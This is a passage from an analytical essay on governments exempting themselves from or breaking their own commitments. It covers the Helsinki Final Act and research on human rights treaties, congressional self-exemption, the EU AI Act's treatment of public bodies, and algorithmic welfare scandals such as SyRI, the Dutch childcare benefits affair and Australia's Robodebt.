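The promises applied to Western governments too. At Belgrade, Soviet delegates criticized racial discrimination and unemployment in the United States and British conduct in Northern Ireland. They also noted that the United States had not ratified the two human rights covenants it was quoting. President Carter signed both on October 5, 1977, the day after the meeting opened. The Senate did not approve the covenant on civil and political rights until 1992, and it has never approved the one on economic, social and cultural rights.

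Some of the criticism changed American conduct. US law let officials refuse visas to foreign communists, which was awkward while the government was demanding freer travel. In 1977 Congress made it much easier for them to get waivers, and gave better compliance with the Final Act as a reason in the statute. In 1979 the US Helsinki Commission published *Fulfilling Our Promises*, a long examination of America's own record that covered prisoners, voting and the treatment of Native Americans. Soviet delegates often raised these subjects to deflect attention from the labor camps, but that did not make the complaints false. The American response looks like a result of the pressure for consistency that Elster describes.

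The two sides still treated critics differently. An American who thought the government was violating the Final Act could sue it or testify to Congress, while the Soviet critic Orlov was in a labor camp.

### Did Helsinki help end communist rule?

Most observers in 1975 assumed that non-intervention would prevail over human rights, LeBlanc recalls in a review of *The Helsinki Effect* (Thomas 2001). Thomas set out to explain why they were wrong, and argues that the Final Act changed what East and West talked about and gave scattered opponents of communist rule a common platform. Thomas interviewed dozens of the officials and activists involved and concludes that the Helsinki norms "contributed directly" to the fall of communism. Michael Cotey Morgan's history *The Final Act* also gives the human rights clauses a large part in transforming the Cold War. New Eastern Europe (2019) found the book's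 argument strong despite some flaws.

Good evidence supports the individual steps. The activists named their groups after Helsinki and organized their reports around its clauses, and Western diplomats used those reports at the review meetings. When the communist governments fell in 1989, people who had spent years doing this work were ready to negotiate with them and, in Havel's case, to become president.

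It is much harder to show that the governments fell because of the Final Act. Only about 1,900 people in Czechoslovakia, a country of more than 15 million, had signed Charter 77 by 1989, although the Center for History and New Media describes a "widespread dissident movement" in Eastern Europe. Poland's Solidarity was the one opposition movement with mass support before 1989. It grew out of strikes over food prices and had some ten million members at its peak. Its first demand, for free trade unions, cited an International Labour Organization convention that Poland had ratified. This supports the general idea that people can use an agreement their government signed against it, though in this case the agreement was not the Final Act.

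Economic historians point to the Soviet economy, which had been slowing since the 1960s. The price of oil, the country's main export, roughly halved in 1986, and Moscow could no longer afford to subsidize its allies. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in 2000 that this decline, together with the cost of military competition with a much richer rival, pushed the Soviet leadership into retreat. Others, such as Archie Brown in *The Gorbachev Factor* (1996), put more weight on Gorbachev himself. Earlier Soviet leaders had sent tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Gorbachev could still have used force, but he decided not to. Economic trouble alone does not explain that decision, since other governments have responded to it with more repression.

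The countries outside the Helsinki process offer a rough check on the Final Act's influence. Albania refused to sign in 1975 and Mongolia had no part in the conference, yet one-party rule ended in both between 1990 and 1992. The Final Act was therefore not necessary for a communist government to fall, although both countries were following the example of allies and neighbors that had signed. Although the text stayed the same, Soviet conduct improved and worsened with relations between the superpowers, depending on how much the Soviet government wanted from the West. About 13,000 Jews left the Soviet Union in 1975 and 51,000 in 1979, but fewer than 1,000 in 1984, after relations had collapsed over the invasion of Afghanistan.

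Thomas's argument therefore explains the form of the opposition more convincingly than the timing of the collapse. The Final Act protected hardly anyone in its first ten years, but it helped activists organize and find foreign support, and it probably made repression more politically damaging once a Soviet leader cared about Western opinion.

### What studies of many treaties found

One case cannot show how often signed promises change how governments behave. Several researchers have studied this question using the UN's human rights treaties, which most countries have ratified and few governments enforce against each other. The Final Act was not a treaty, so these studies do not test it, but they cover the same kind of promise.

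*Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway, 2002) used data on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's representation in politics in 166 countries over nearly forty years. Countries that ratify treaties tend to have better records anyway, so Hathaway controlled for other influences, including wealth, war, democracy and the previous year's record. With those controls, the association between ratification and a country's record was usually close to zero, and sometimes ratification was associated with a worse record. Parties to the Genocide Convention, for example, had worse records than expected once Hathaway allowed for lasting differences between countries. Parties to the Convention Against Torture had worse records than expected only without that adjustment. In full democracies, however, ratification was associated with better practice.

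Hathaway's explanation is that ratifying a treaty lets a government express a commitment with little effort. If nobody checks what the government does next, ratification can relieve pressure for real reform. But Hathaway warns that abusive governments may be more inclined to ratify, and that outsiders may simply learn more about abuses in countries that have ratified.

In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui studied 153 states from 1976 to 1999. They scored each state's repression every year on a five-point scale covering murder, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment, based mainly on the US State Department's annual reports. They then compared the scores with how many of six core UN human rights treaties the state had ratified and how many international non-governmental organizations its citizens belonged to. Repression tended to be worse in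 states that had ratified more treaties and milder in states whose citizens belonged to more of these organizations. They estimated that an autocracy with average links to such organizations had a 28% chance of widespread repression if it had ratified none of the treaties and 42% if it had ratified all six.

They call this the "paradox of empty promises". Governments sign for show, a case of decoupling, but activists then use the signature against them. The two researchers note that Thomas had made a similar argument about Helsinki. Neither half of the finding is secure. The association between treaties and worse repression lost its statistical significance when the researchers allowed for differences between years. The association between memberships and less repression may arise partly because governments that are easing repression let their citizens join more organizations. *Justice Lost*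 (2007), by the same two researchers, asked whether the worst governments just needed more time, and found that treaties mostly made no difference to them even many years later.

*Mobilizing for Human Rights* (Simmons, 2009) reached a more favorable conclusion. Ratifying treaties led to better practice on average, and the improvement was clearest in the large group of countries that are neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. Simmons expected this because people in stable democracies already have most of the rights in question and so have little reason to mobilize for them, while people in stable autocracies have strong reasons but little chance of success. In the countries between, citizens can put treaties on the political agenda, cite them in court or organize around them. The book examines why governments ratify as well as what they do afterwards. It tests 118 variables on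 worldwide data about civil and political rights, torture, women and children, and adds case studies of torture in Chile and Israel and of women's rights in Japan and Colombia.

In surveys described in *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Simmons (2012) also tested whether people care that their government has signed a treaty. The surveys asked people in the United States and Colombia whether their country should limit psychological abuse of detainees even if this made intelligence harder to collect. Half of the respondents also learned that their country had ratified the Convention Against Torture, which prohibits such abuse. In the United States, 67% of this group said yes, compared with 56% of the other respondents. In Colombia, the shares were 50% and 37%. Most respondents were academics and students, many of them at international relations conferences, so the general public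 may care less.

In 1975 the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia were stable autocracies, where Simmons would expect a promise to achieve least, and the arrests fit that expectation. By 1988 the Soviet Union was changing quickly, and the same promises had become more useful. Simmons suggests that totalitarian governments may have underestimated this possibility when they signed. Simmons acknowledges that a non-binding text such as the Final Act can raise expectations much as a treaty does, but notes that in some countries people can invoke a treaty in court.

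### How a flat record can hide an improvement

All of these studies depend on counts of abuses. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argues that monitors such as Amnesty International and the State Department now look harder for abuse, look in more places, and classify more acts as abuse.

Suppose a government tortures 1,000 people in one year and monitors find a tenth of the cases. Over the next nine years, the government tortures fewer people and the monitors find a larger share of the cases.

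| Year | People tortured | Share of cases found | Cases on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| 5 | 800 | 12.5% | 100 |
| 10 | 500 | 20% | 100 |

Torture has fallen by half, but the number of recorded cases has not changed. If the monitors had found 30% of the cases in year 10, the recorded number would have risen to 150 and the government would appear to be getting worse. If the government had ratified a treaty in year 5, a researcher who relied on the record would conclude that the treaty had done nothing or had done harm.

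The torture section of the State Department's annual report on Guatemala, for example, had 329 words in 1981, 562 in 1991 and 3,669 in 2001. Researchers who scored the reports rated torture as "frequent" in both 1981 and 2001, although in 1981 the army was massacring villagers in a civil war that ended in 1996. The definition of torture has also widened. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights said that acts it had once classed as inhuman treatment might count as torture in future.

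Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui had considered a version of this problem. They compared State Department reports on 14 countries three years before and three years after each ratified the Convention Against Torture, and saw no systematic increase in reporting. But in their published figures, the average section on torture grew from about 256 words to about 551, and the section grew for 11 of the 14 countries. Ratification may not have caused this growth. If reports were getting longer everywhere, later years would have both more ratifications and stricter monitoring, and a statistical model could attribute the effects of one to the other.

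To correct for this, Fariss used two kinds of evidence. Monitors don't revise their old annual reports, so each one reflects the standards of its time. Researchers who list genocides and other mass killings do update their lists as new evidence appears. Fariss built a statistical model that uses both to estimate a government's true respect for rights, which can't be observed directly. The model keeps the standard fixed for the lists of killings but lets the standard behind the annual reports change from year to year. In the resulting estimates, which cover 1949 to 2010, respect for rights improves over time, and ratifying the Convention Against Torture is associated with better conduct. Fariss's follow-up, *The Changing Standard of Accountability*, reports a positive association for UN human rights treaties more generally.

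The weak point is the assumption that mass killings can serve as a fixed measure for other abuses. A government may stop massacring people and go on torturing them. In 2018 David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov replaced the data on torture and other lesser abuses with random numbers, ran Fariss's model again and got the same upward trend, which suggests that the trend came from the data on killings. Fariss replied that they had offered little evidence that monitoring standards had stayed the same. Monitors clearly do look harder than they did in the 1970s, but nobody has a reliable measure of how much harder, and whether treaties appear to help depends partly on that.

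The Helsinki groups faced an extreme form of the same difficulty, because their purpose was to document abuses that had gone unreported. Reports of Soviet violations multiplied after 1976, and much of the increase must have come from the new reporting. Activists revived the Moscow Helsinki Group in 1989, and it monitored Russia until a Moscow court dissolved it in January 2023, after the Justice Ministry complained that it had worked outside its home region. With the group gone, researchers are likely to find fewer abuses in Russia even if officials commit as many as before.

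## Lawmakers who exempt the state: the US Congress and the EU AI Act

The governments at Helsinki broke promises they had signed. A legislature can avoid that embarrassment by exempting itself from the laws it writes, as the US Congress did for most of the twentieth century. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, which set a national minimum wage, did not cover congressional staff. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the workplace safety law of 1970 also excluded nearly all of them, and in 1978 Senator John Glenn called Congress "the last plantation".

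Supporters of the Constitution had promised the opposite. *The Federalist* No. 57, a 1788 essay that most scholars attribute to James Madison, answered critics who feared that the House of Representatives would serve a wealthy few. It argued that House members "can make no law which will not have its full operation on themselves" and their friends, so they would share everyone else's interests. But no clause in the Constitution requires laws to bind the members who pass them. Madison relied on the "vigilant and manly spirit" of Americans to prevent exceptions, and warned that people who tolerated a law that did not bind the legislature would tolerate "any thing but liberty".

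Americans tolerated several laws that exempted Congress. In 1974 Representative Otto Passman of Louisiana dismissed an aide, Shirley Davis, and explained in a letter that it was "essential" to have a man in the job. A private employer could hardly have defended that letter under the Civil Rights Act, but the Act did not cover Davis, so she had to sue under the Constitution. In 1979 the Supreme Court let her case proceed by five votes to four.

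### What Congress changed in 1995

In January 1995 a new Republican majority made the Congressional Accountability Act its first law. The act applied eleven labor, civil rights and safety laws to the legislative branch and created an Office of Compliance, now the Office of Congressional Workplace Rights, to handle complaints and inspect buildings. Employees could take claims to a hearing or a federal court.

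Some conduct did change. The office's inspectors reported more than 13,000 safety hazards on Capitol Hill in 2005 and 2006, and fewer than half as many four years later. Harassment was harder to expose because employees had to go through counseling and mediation, and then wait, before suing. A Treasury fund paid any settlement, usually confidentially. In 2017 the office disclosed that it had paid about $17 million in 264 settlements and awards over twenty years, for claims of all kinds, not just harassment. A 2018 reform made counseling and mediation optional and required members of Congress to repay the Treasury for payments over harassment or retaliation they had personally committed.

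The 1995 Act also left gaps. The Freedom of Information Act still does not apply to Congress, and congressional employees lack the whistleblower protection that most federal employees have. Members' personal staff could unionize only after their chamber approved regulations. The House approved them in May 2022, but a new majority suspended them in January 2023. The Senate has never approved any.

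Defenders of these exemptions usually cite the separation of powers. The president appoints the heads of the agencies that enforce employment law, and could use them to harass opponents in Congress. The Constitution also protects legislators from being questioned outside Congress about their legislative work. These concerns are serious, but the 1995 Act suggests they justify giving Congress a separate enforcer more than they justify giving it different rules. Congress accepted much the same duties as other employers and had its own office supervise them, with the courts as a backstop. The arrangement isn't fully independent, because congressional leaders appoint the office's board. But the Act also requires any committee that reports a bill on employment or public access to explain how the bill applies to Congress or why it doesn't.

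### The EU AI Act, article by article

The EU AI Act generally applies to the state. Its duties fall on "providers", who develop AI systems, and "deployers", who use them, and both definitions include public authorities. Particular articles treat governments differently, and the EU amended some of these in July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the changes to the text.

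The Act's broadest exclusion, in Article 2(3), is for AI supplied or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whatever type of organization is involved. It covers a private company that builds a targeting system for an army, but not a police force or a welfare office. If the police later use the army's system, the Act applies to it.

The EU had a legal reason for this, since its treaties leave national security to the member states. But a government may be the first to decide whether monitoring a protest movement counts as national security or as policing, though its decision is not necessarily final. In a 2020 case about telephone and internet data, the EU's Court of Justice held that a government could not escape EU law merely by citing national security. Still, people can't challenge how a system is classified unless they know it exists.

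Article 5 bans police from using live face recognition and similar biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack, and to find suspects in certain crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

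Even then, the police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for. A court or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, the police can start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours and delete all the data if it is refused. The police can do none of this unless their member state has passed a law permitting it.

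These are exceptions to a ban that applies only to law enforcement, although privacy campaigners often treat them as a privilege for the police. That ban does not cover shops that scan customers' faces, though data protection law restricts the practice. Other parts of Article 5 do favor the state. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, but this ban does not cover police interviews or border checks. The Act treats those uses as "high-risk", so they are lawful if the system meets certain requirements. It treats police searches of recorded footage the same way.

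The current text of the EU AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 49*, requires public bodies to register their use of most high-risk systems in an EU database. Private users have no such duty. But entries for policing, migration, asylum and border control contain less information and go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see, so the public learns least about the systems that can lead to an arrest or a deportation. *Annex II*, from the civil liberties group Statewatch, marks the details that these entries leave out, including the summary of the assessment that public bodies must make of a system's effects on people's rights.

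Article 99 allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, on a company that breaks the prohibitions. But each member state decides whether and how much to fine its own public bodies, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. The maximum for the EU's own institutions is €1.5 million. The General Data Protection Regulation gave member states the same choice over public bodies. Germany ruled out such fines and Ireland capped them at €1 million. Governments can fairly argue that fining a public body only moves taxpayers' money around, and that an order to stop using a system is more useful. But a fine still reduces the budget of the office responsible and attracts attention that a private order would not.

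### Who got more time

The July 2026 amendments postponed most duties for high-risk systems. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the new dates, and *Article 111* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the deadlines for older systems.

| Systems | Original date | Date since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as policing, welfare and hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
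| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 | Unchanged |
| AI in the EU's large border, visa and police databases, if in service before August 2, 2027 | December 31, 2030 | Unchanged |

The two deadlines in 2030 give the state extra time to comply, but companies can avoid the rules for longer. A company that already has a high-risk system when the rules start to apply can keep using it indefinitely without meeting them, unless someone significantly changes its design. A public authority with the same system must comply by August 2030. The EU's own databases, which mostly hold information about migrants and travelers, have the latest deadline.

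The reasons for the postponement are also awkward for governments. The preamble cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national enforcement authorities, which member states should have designated by August 2025. The governments' delay helped push back the deadline for everyone, even though a company that missed its own deadline could expect a fine.

### Duties that fall mainly on public bodies

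In contrast to these concessions, Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment. Before first using most kinds of high-risk system, a public body must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups of people it may affect and what harm it could do them. It must also explain who will oversee the system and how people can complain, and send the results to the national supervisor. Private organizations that provide public services have the same duty, as do banks that score borrowers and insurers that price life and health cover, but an ordinary employer that uses AI to sort job applications does not. Public bodies now do not have to start these assessments until December 2027.

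An assessment of this kind resembles the environmental statements that NEPA requires, and it could become a formality for the same reasons. Whether it does depends largely on who can read it and object. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request documents about high-risk systems. Under the 2026 amendments, they send requests made under the Act to the AI market supervisor, which must answer without undue delay, instead of to the organization itself. The change may do little harm, because rights bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask an organization directly.

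### A treaty that starts with the state

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, reverses the usual order by binding public authorities first, along with companies acting for them. For other private companies, each government must formally declare whether it will apply the convention's rules or take "other appropriate measures". The United States had reportedly pressed to leave private companies out by default. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), five of the eleven non-member states that helped negotiate the text were Latin American and none was African.

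The difference comes largely from what each organization is for. The EU wrote the AI Act mainly under its power to regulate the single market, so it started with products and the companies that sell them. The Council of Europe exists to protect people from their governments, and its human rights treaties normally bind states.

Yet even this convention excludes national defense and lets governments exempt their national security activities. Unlike Article 2(3) of the AI Act, it still requires those national security activities to comply with international human rights law and respect democratic institutions. But enforcement is weak, because governments report to a conference of the other parties, much as they answered to one another at the Helsinki follow-up meetings.

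### American agencies under White House rules

In the United States, the rules for federal agencies' own use of AI come mostly from the White House. In March 2024, the Biden administration's budget office told agencies to adopt safeguards by December for any AI that affected people's rights or safety, or stop using it. In December 2024, agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI and classified 227 of them as affecting rights or safety. Most of the 227 received extra time to comply.

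The Trump administration, which had already revoked Biden's main AI order, replaced the memo in April 2025 but kept much of its structure. The new memo covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. By April 2026, agencies had to test these systems before using them, assess their likely impact, monitor them, train the staff who run them and give people a way to appeal.

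An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements for a particular system after finding in writing that the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably obstruct critical work. The agency must report each waiver to the budget office, review it every year and publish a summary. This process is more open than the closed section of the EU database. But the officer works for the agency that wants the waiver, the budget office answers to the same president, and the memo gives the public no right to sue. The memo also doesn't cover national security systems.

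President Trump's July 2025 executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" also set a standard for companies that sell language models to the government. It requires agencies to buy only models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into the models' answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. Contracts must require the vendor to pay for removing its model if the agency ends the contract because the vendor broke these terms. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget explained how agencies should write the principles into contracts, mainly by asking vendors for documents about their models.

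A government may reasonably refuse to pay for a partisan product, and the order does not regulate what companies sell to anyone else. It also lets vendors comply largely by disclosing information such as a model's standing instructions, without handing over the model's weights. But the government both defines neutrality and judges whether the vendor has achieved it. The order's main example of an ideology to avoid is diversity, equity and inclusion, and it gives no example from the political right. A Democratic president could use the same contract terms in the opposite direction. A vendor that loses a contract can dispute the termination, but no independent body checks whether the government's standard is neutral. The Pentagon has since also used its buying power to ask AI suppliers to permit "any lawful use" of their models.

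### How many governments regulate themselves

The EU and the United States might be unusual. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) covers 135 countries and jurisdictions. Researchers in each one collected public evidence of laws, policies and government activity from November 2023 to September 2025, and a separate team checked it. Government policy makes up 60% of a country's score, wider conditions such as the rule of law 30%, and the work of civil society groups 10%. The index then deducts points for credible evidence that the government has used AI in ways that pose an unacceptable risk to rights or democracy. These uses include mass biometric surveillance, social scoring and AI in armed conflict, the last of which the AI Act excludes from its scope.

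All but seven governments had made some commitment to responsible AI, but the average score was about 35 out of 100. Transparency policies were the most common type, and 58% of countries had one. Only 18% required the government to disclose its own algorithmic systems, the lowest figure for any of the 17 policy areas. The next lowest was 26%, for rules on fair and accountable government purchasing of AI. Adams and colleagues conclude that governments treat AI as something to regulate in the market but not to account for in their own work.

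The gap is real, but those two percentages probably overstate it. Many of the transparency policies are non-binding, and some apply to the state as well as to companies. The index also counted EU law as a transparency policy for the 21 EU countries it covered, but not as a rule on government disclosure, even though Article 49 requires public bodies to register many of their systems. Counting it as both would raise the 18% to about a third at most. Governments have not been especially strict with companies either. Schwab and colleagues studied rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU, and found that only 22% of the provisions were in binding law.

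Adams and colleagues found credible evidence of unacceptable uses in 35 countries, and more than half of the cases involved mass biometric surveillance. The list includes Canada, Germany and Australia as well as Belarus and Myanmar. It records whether such a use occurred, not how harmful it was, so it doesn't show that these governments behave equally badly. The index includes a caveat that closer scrutiny can make a country's record look worse, as it can with counts of human rights abuses. Canada, for example, requires federal departments to assess automated decision systems and publish information about them, which makes misuse easier to find.

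Colombia shows that a country does not have to be wealthy to require disclosure. In September 2025, two of its oversight bodies issued a joint directive that requires the state to publish the purpose of an algorithmic system, the data it uses and who developed it. The directive also provides for access to the source code or a meaningful explanation.

### Secrecy and its substitutes

Governments have good reasons to keep some uses of AI secret, because an adversary can read anything the public can. If the police published where they use face recognition, a kidnapper could avoid those places. A description of a cyber weapon might help the target block it, and could expose the agents who gathered the information behind it. These arguments are strongest for a particular operation while it is under way, and much weaker for general rules, yearly totals and operations that ended long ago.

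One response is to tell a small group of legislators instead of the public. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for offensive cyber operations that could affect civilian infrastructure and that an AI system can start without a human approving each attack. Within 72 hours of authorizing such an operation, the government would have to notify a legislative committee that can handle classified material. The notice would identify the targets and likely side effects, and confirm who was responsible and that someone had weighed the expected harm. The committee could question the officials who did the review in closed session and would later publish a censored summary.

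They looked in six countries for committees that could lawfully receive such a notice today, and found at most one. The laws that let these committees see secrets often bar them from reviewing current operations. Australia's committee may not review particular operations, whether past, present or proposed. Britain's may consider an operation only if the committee and the prime minister agree that it is over, so the prime minister can block scrutiny of the government. India's has no legal right to classified briefings. The possible exception is the US Congress, whose intelligence committees are supposed to hear about covert action in advance.

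American law is still inconsistent about reporting military operations to Congress. The Pentagon must notify Congress within 48 hours of certain sensitive operations, such as a raid to kill or capture a particular person. For offensive cyber operations, it must give a briefing once a quarter, which need not discuss any operation individually. Malik and colleagues therefore present their proposal for the United States as a tighter version of an existing duty.

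Their reading of the statutes is plausible, though they did the coding themselves and checked it with a language model instead of a second human expert. The historical evidence is weaker. They cite three state cyber operations, including Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and report that no legislature reviewed any of them beforehand, but a secret briefing might have left no public trace. They admit that nobody has tested whether closed questioning would deter officials from giving an empty notice. A government could avoid an earlier version of the duty by never formally deciding that an operation qualified, so they propose attaching the duty to the authorization itself. They model their handling of secrecy on Canada, where a minister can block a parliamentary committee from reviewing a current operation if the review would cause harm. The minister must give reasons,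 and the committee can proceed once the operation ends.

Notification leaves the decision with the executive, so requiring parliament's consent is a stronger substitute. In Germany, the Bundestag must normally approve a deployment of armed forces abroad before it begins, although the government can act at once in an emergency and seek approval afterwards. Requiring a parliament to approve every cyber operation would be too slow and too public, but a parliament can approve a category of use and leave individual cases to a judge. The AI Act's rules on live face recognition take this approach and add annual reports that leave out sensitive details.

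In 2019 San Francisco's board of supervisors banned city departments from using face recognition and required them to get its approval before using most other surveillance tools. The rules applied to the city government and left private businesses free to use face recognition. In March 2024 voters loosened the approval requirement for the police, who may now use a new tool for up to a year before submitting a policy for the board's approval.

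## Welfare agencies judged for their algorithms in the Netherlands and Australia

Welfare agencies seldom get the exemptions that legislators write for armies and intelligence services. In the 2010s, the Dutch and Australian governments used automated systems to look for people who had been overpaid benefits, and both broke rules they had already accepted. Courts eventually held the Netherlands to the European Convention on Human Rights, which it had ratified in 1954, and Australia to its own social security law, which set out how to calculate a claimant's income.

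### The risk model that the Dutch government kept secret

The Dutch parliament gave SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie (system risk indication), its own legal basis in 2014. According to the Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), two or more public bodies, such as a city council and the tax administration, asked the minister of social affairs to run a SyRI project. A processor replaced people's names with codes and linked the bodies' files. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, property and housing, and the court found it hard to imagine any personal data that would not qualify.

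A risk model then gave each person points for certain indicators, with more points for rarer ones, and flagged anyone whose total passed a cut-off. One example from the law's history was a person who had several garages in one neighborhood and registered several vehicles in a short time. Inspectorate staff checked the flagged records for false hits and sent the bodies a "risk report" on anyone they thought worth investigating. A report could not be the only reason to penalize someone, but the minister could keep it for two years without telling the person.

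Civil liberties groups, two writers and a trade union federation took the government to court, with support from Philip Alston, the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty. They relied on the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Dutch courts may not strike down an act of parliament for violating the national constitution, but they must set it aside if it conflicts with a binding treaty, which parliament cannot change alone.

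The court agreed with the government that benefit fraud was a serious problem, that linking files could help fight it, and that risk profiles did not in themselves violate Article 8. But the government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, because it feared that people would adjust their behavior to avoid detection. It assured the court that SyRI was a "simple decision tree" that compared existing facts, but the judges replied that they could not check this.

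The secrecy decided the case because the other safeguards depended on somebody being able to see the model. People could hardly defend themselves against a risk report if they did not know why the model had flagged them, or even that it had. The judges could not tell whether the model singled out people with low incomes or an immigrant background, which was a real danger because the government admitted using SyRI only in "problem districts". Staff checked for false hits, but this did not reassure the court because the government also kept the final selection method secret.

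On February 5, 2020, the court declared that the SyRI legislation had no binding effect, and the government did not appeal. The court objected that the law offered neither insight into the model nor other safeguards to compensate for its secrecy, so a law that let an independent body inspect the model in confidence might have survived. The court did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone, but it had no way to check without seeing the model.

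### How Dutch parents became fraud suspects

The childcare benefits scandal was much larger than the SyRI case and involved different systems, run by the Dutch tax administration. The administration's benefits office paid parents in advance for part of their childcare costs, and parents later had to show that they had paid the rest.

Families came under suspicion in two main ways. From 2013, a special team investigated childcare agencies that it suspected of fraud, and the office stopped payments to their customers as a group. In 2014 it did this to about 300 families who used one agency in Eindhoven. The office also used a model trained on past cases to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but the system did not show them why a score was high.

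The office then applied an all-or-nothing rule that made parents repay the whole year's benefit, often more than €10,000, if they could not document a small part of their own contribution. The country's highest administrative court approved this reading of the law until October 2019. The model selected some of the families, but this rule caused most of the damage.

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax administration, wrote a memo advising that the office had treated the Eindhoven families wrongly and should compensate them. Senior officials disregarded it. That August the national ombudsman also called for compensation, but the government did not apologize until 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), which concluded that the treatment of parents had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee blamed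 ministers and officials, as well as parliament for demanding tough laws and the courts for upholding them.

Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned on January 15, 2021, with an election already due in March. Rutte's party won the election, and he stayed on as prime minister. The data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in December 2021 for unlawfully using nationality data, and another €3.7 million in April 2022 for a secret fraud blacklist of more than 270,000 people. Prosecutors had already declined to open a criminal case against the tax administration, partly because Dutch law makes the central government immune from prosecution.

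### Compensation that is still unfinished

In December 2020 the government promised €30,000 to every parent it recognized as a victim. By 2026 it had assessed nearly all the applications in full, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), a progress report to parliament. Parents who lost more than €30,000 can claim extra damages, but these claims are moving slowly. Palmen, now the state secretary in charge of compensation, wants everyone entitled to extra damages to have an offer by the end of 2027.

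Four in five of these parents take their claim to SGH, an independent foundation, though the finance ministry's online service is about three times as fast. Some may not want to deal with the ministry that wronged them. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that the foundation completes about 300 cases a month but needs to complete at least 675. The total budget is approaching €12 billion, and thousands of formal objections are pending, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*.

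The government has also paid people it did not owe. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarizes an investigation by the newspaper NRC. Seven people closely involved in the assessments told NRC that the ministry had wrongly recognized at least 20,000 parents as victims. Senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings, and real victims waited longer as a result. The test was lenient, which was understandable after years of impossible demands for receipts. The ministry won't ask for the money back.

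On November 25, 2026, the Hague court held the state liable for harm to the children of one mother, according to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*. The benefits office had demanded money back from her for eight separate years. It deducted part of the debt from other benefits, including help with rent and health insurance, until the family was in serious financial distress. The state argued that the children had already received a payment under a special scheme. The court replied that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child required officials to consider the children's interests, but stressed that the case was exceptional and did not settle other children's claims.

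### Robodebt's arithmetic

Australia's welfare payments depend on what a person earns in each two-week period. The tax office gave the Department of Human Services only the total an employer had paid someone over a longer period, often the whole year. From 2015 to 2019 the department ran a scheme, soon known as Robodebt, that spread that total evenly across the period and compared the resulting average with the income recipients had reported at the time.

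Suppose someone earns A$26,000 from July to December, the first half of the Australian financial year, and then loses the job. They claim benefits from January to June and correctly report no income. To keep the numbers simple, assume the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 in that fortnight.

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
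| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | A$600 |
| Benefit due after averaging | None claimed | A$150 |
| Supposed overpayment | None | A$450 |

The supposed debt comes to A$5,850 over 13 fortnights, though the person owes nothing. Averaging is accurate when pay is steady, but many benefit claimants have irregular work or claim for only part of the year. Deanna Amato had worked full-time for the first half of a financial year and then begun studying. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford writes in Austaxpolicy, a tax policy blog, that her debt came from averaging those wages over the whole year.

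In November 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ, the magazine of the Law Society of New South Wales. The proposal still went to the cabinet in 2015 without a plan to change the law. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the department similar advice in draft, and the department did not have it finalised.

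Amato sued with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. In November 2019, five years after the first legal advice, the government conceded the case, and the Federal Court declared by consent that the debt was invalid because the department had no evidence that could support it. A few days earlier, the government had announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone.

### What happened to the money and the officials

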